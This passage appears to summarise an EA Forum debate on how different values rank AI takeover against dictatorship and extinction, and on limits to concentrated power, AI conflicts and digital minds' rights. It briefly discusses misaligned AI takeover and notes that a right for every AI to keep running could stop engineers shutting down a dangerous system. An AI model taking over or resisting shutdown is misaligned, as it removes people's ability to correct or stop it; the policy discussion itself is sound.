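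People who agree that AI takeover is bad may still rank it differently against other disasters. Greenblatt, commenting on Tremlett's announcement, ranked a human dictatorship above human extinction, and human extinction above a takeover by misaligned AI. He put takeover last because if life on Earth ended, aliens might eventually use much of the same space, and he expected them to share more of his values than the AI would. On this ranking, a human dictatorship would be a great improvement on an AI takeover. Someone who thinks human dictators are more likely to be cruel might disagree. They would want alignment researchers to worry about whom an AI obeys as well as whether it obeys, and to add safeguards against near misses.

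**Limits on concentrated power**, such as the safeguards against AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues recommend, have little value if only the number of survivors counts, unless a struggle for power would start a war. They matter much more to anyone who worries about lock-in. Tyler John, another symposium guest, described attempts to change humanity's long-term path as power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted this was cynical. His warning is fair to anyone with a detailed plan for the future, but it applies less to rules that also restrict the people who propose them.

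These limits can clash with preventing extinction. If thousands of groups have AI that could design a deadly virus, no group can dominate the others, but any of them could kill everyone. Governments could reduce this conflict by sharing control over dangerous AI without sharing the AI itself. For example, they could require several institutions to approve its use and let outsiders inspect it but not copy it.

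**Preventing the worst AI conflicts** is a priority for people who put reducing suffering first. Developers could train AI systems never to threaten to cause suffering, and test how they respond when others make such threats. A contributor to the debate week wanted someone to build a "bargain solver", a tool to help AI systems find agreements that give each group as much as possible of what it cares about most.

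A war between AI systems could also kill everyone, so people who put survival first have a reason to help prevent one. They might still oppose a ban on all threats, since countries rely on the threat of retaliation to deter nuclear attacks. A ban on threats to torture people or digital minds would leave nuclear deterrence in place.

The views differ most clearly on **the rights of digital minds**. Siebe Rozendal, another commenter on Tremlett's announcement, pointed out that work on digital sentience has little effect on extinction risk but a large effect on the value of the future. But if digital minds feel nothing, giving them rights could waste resources and give power to machines with no wellbeing.

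It is also hard to know what to aim for. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. According to *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, the EA Forum later chose a related question for another debate, whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, go well for other sentient beings too.

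Some AI rights could make extinction more likely. If the law gave every AI a right to keep running, engineers might be unable to switch off a dangerous one. A ban on making digital minds suffer wouldn't have this effect. Engineers could also stop a dangerous system and store a copy instead of deleting it, so that people could decide whether to run it again once they knew more.
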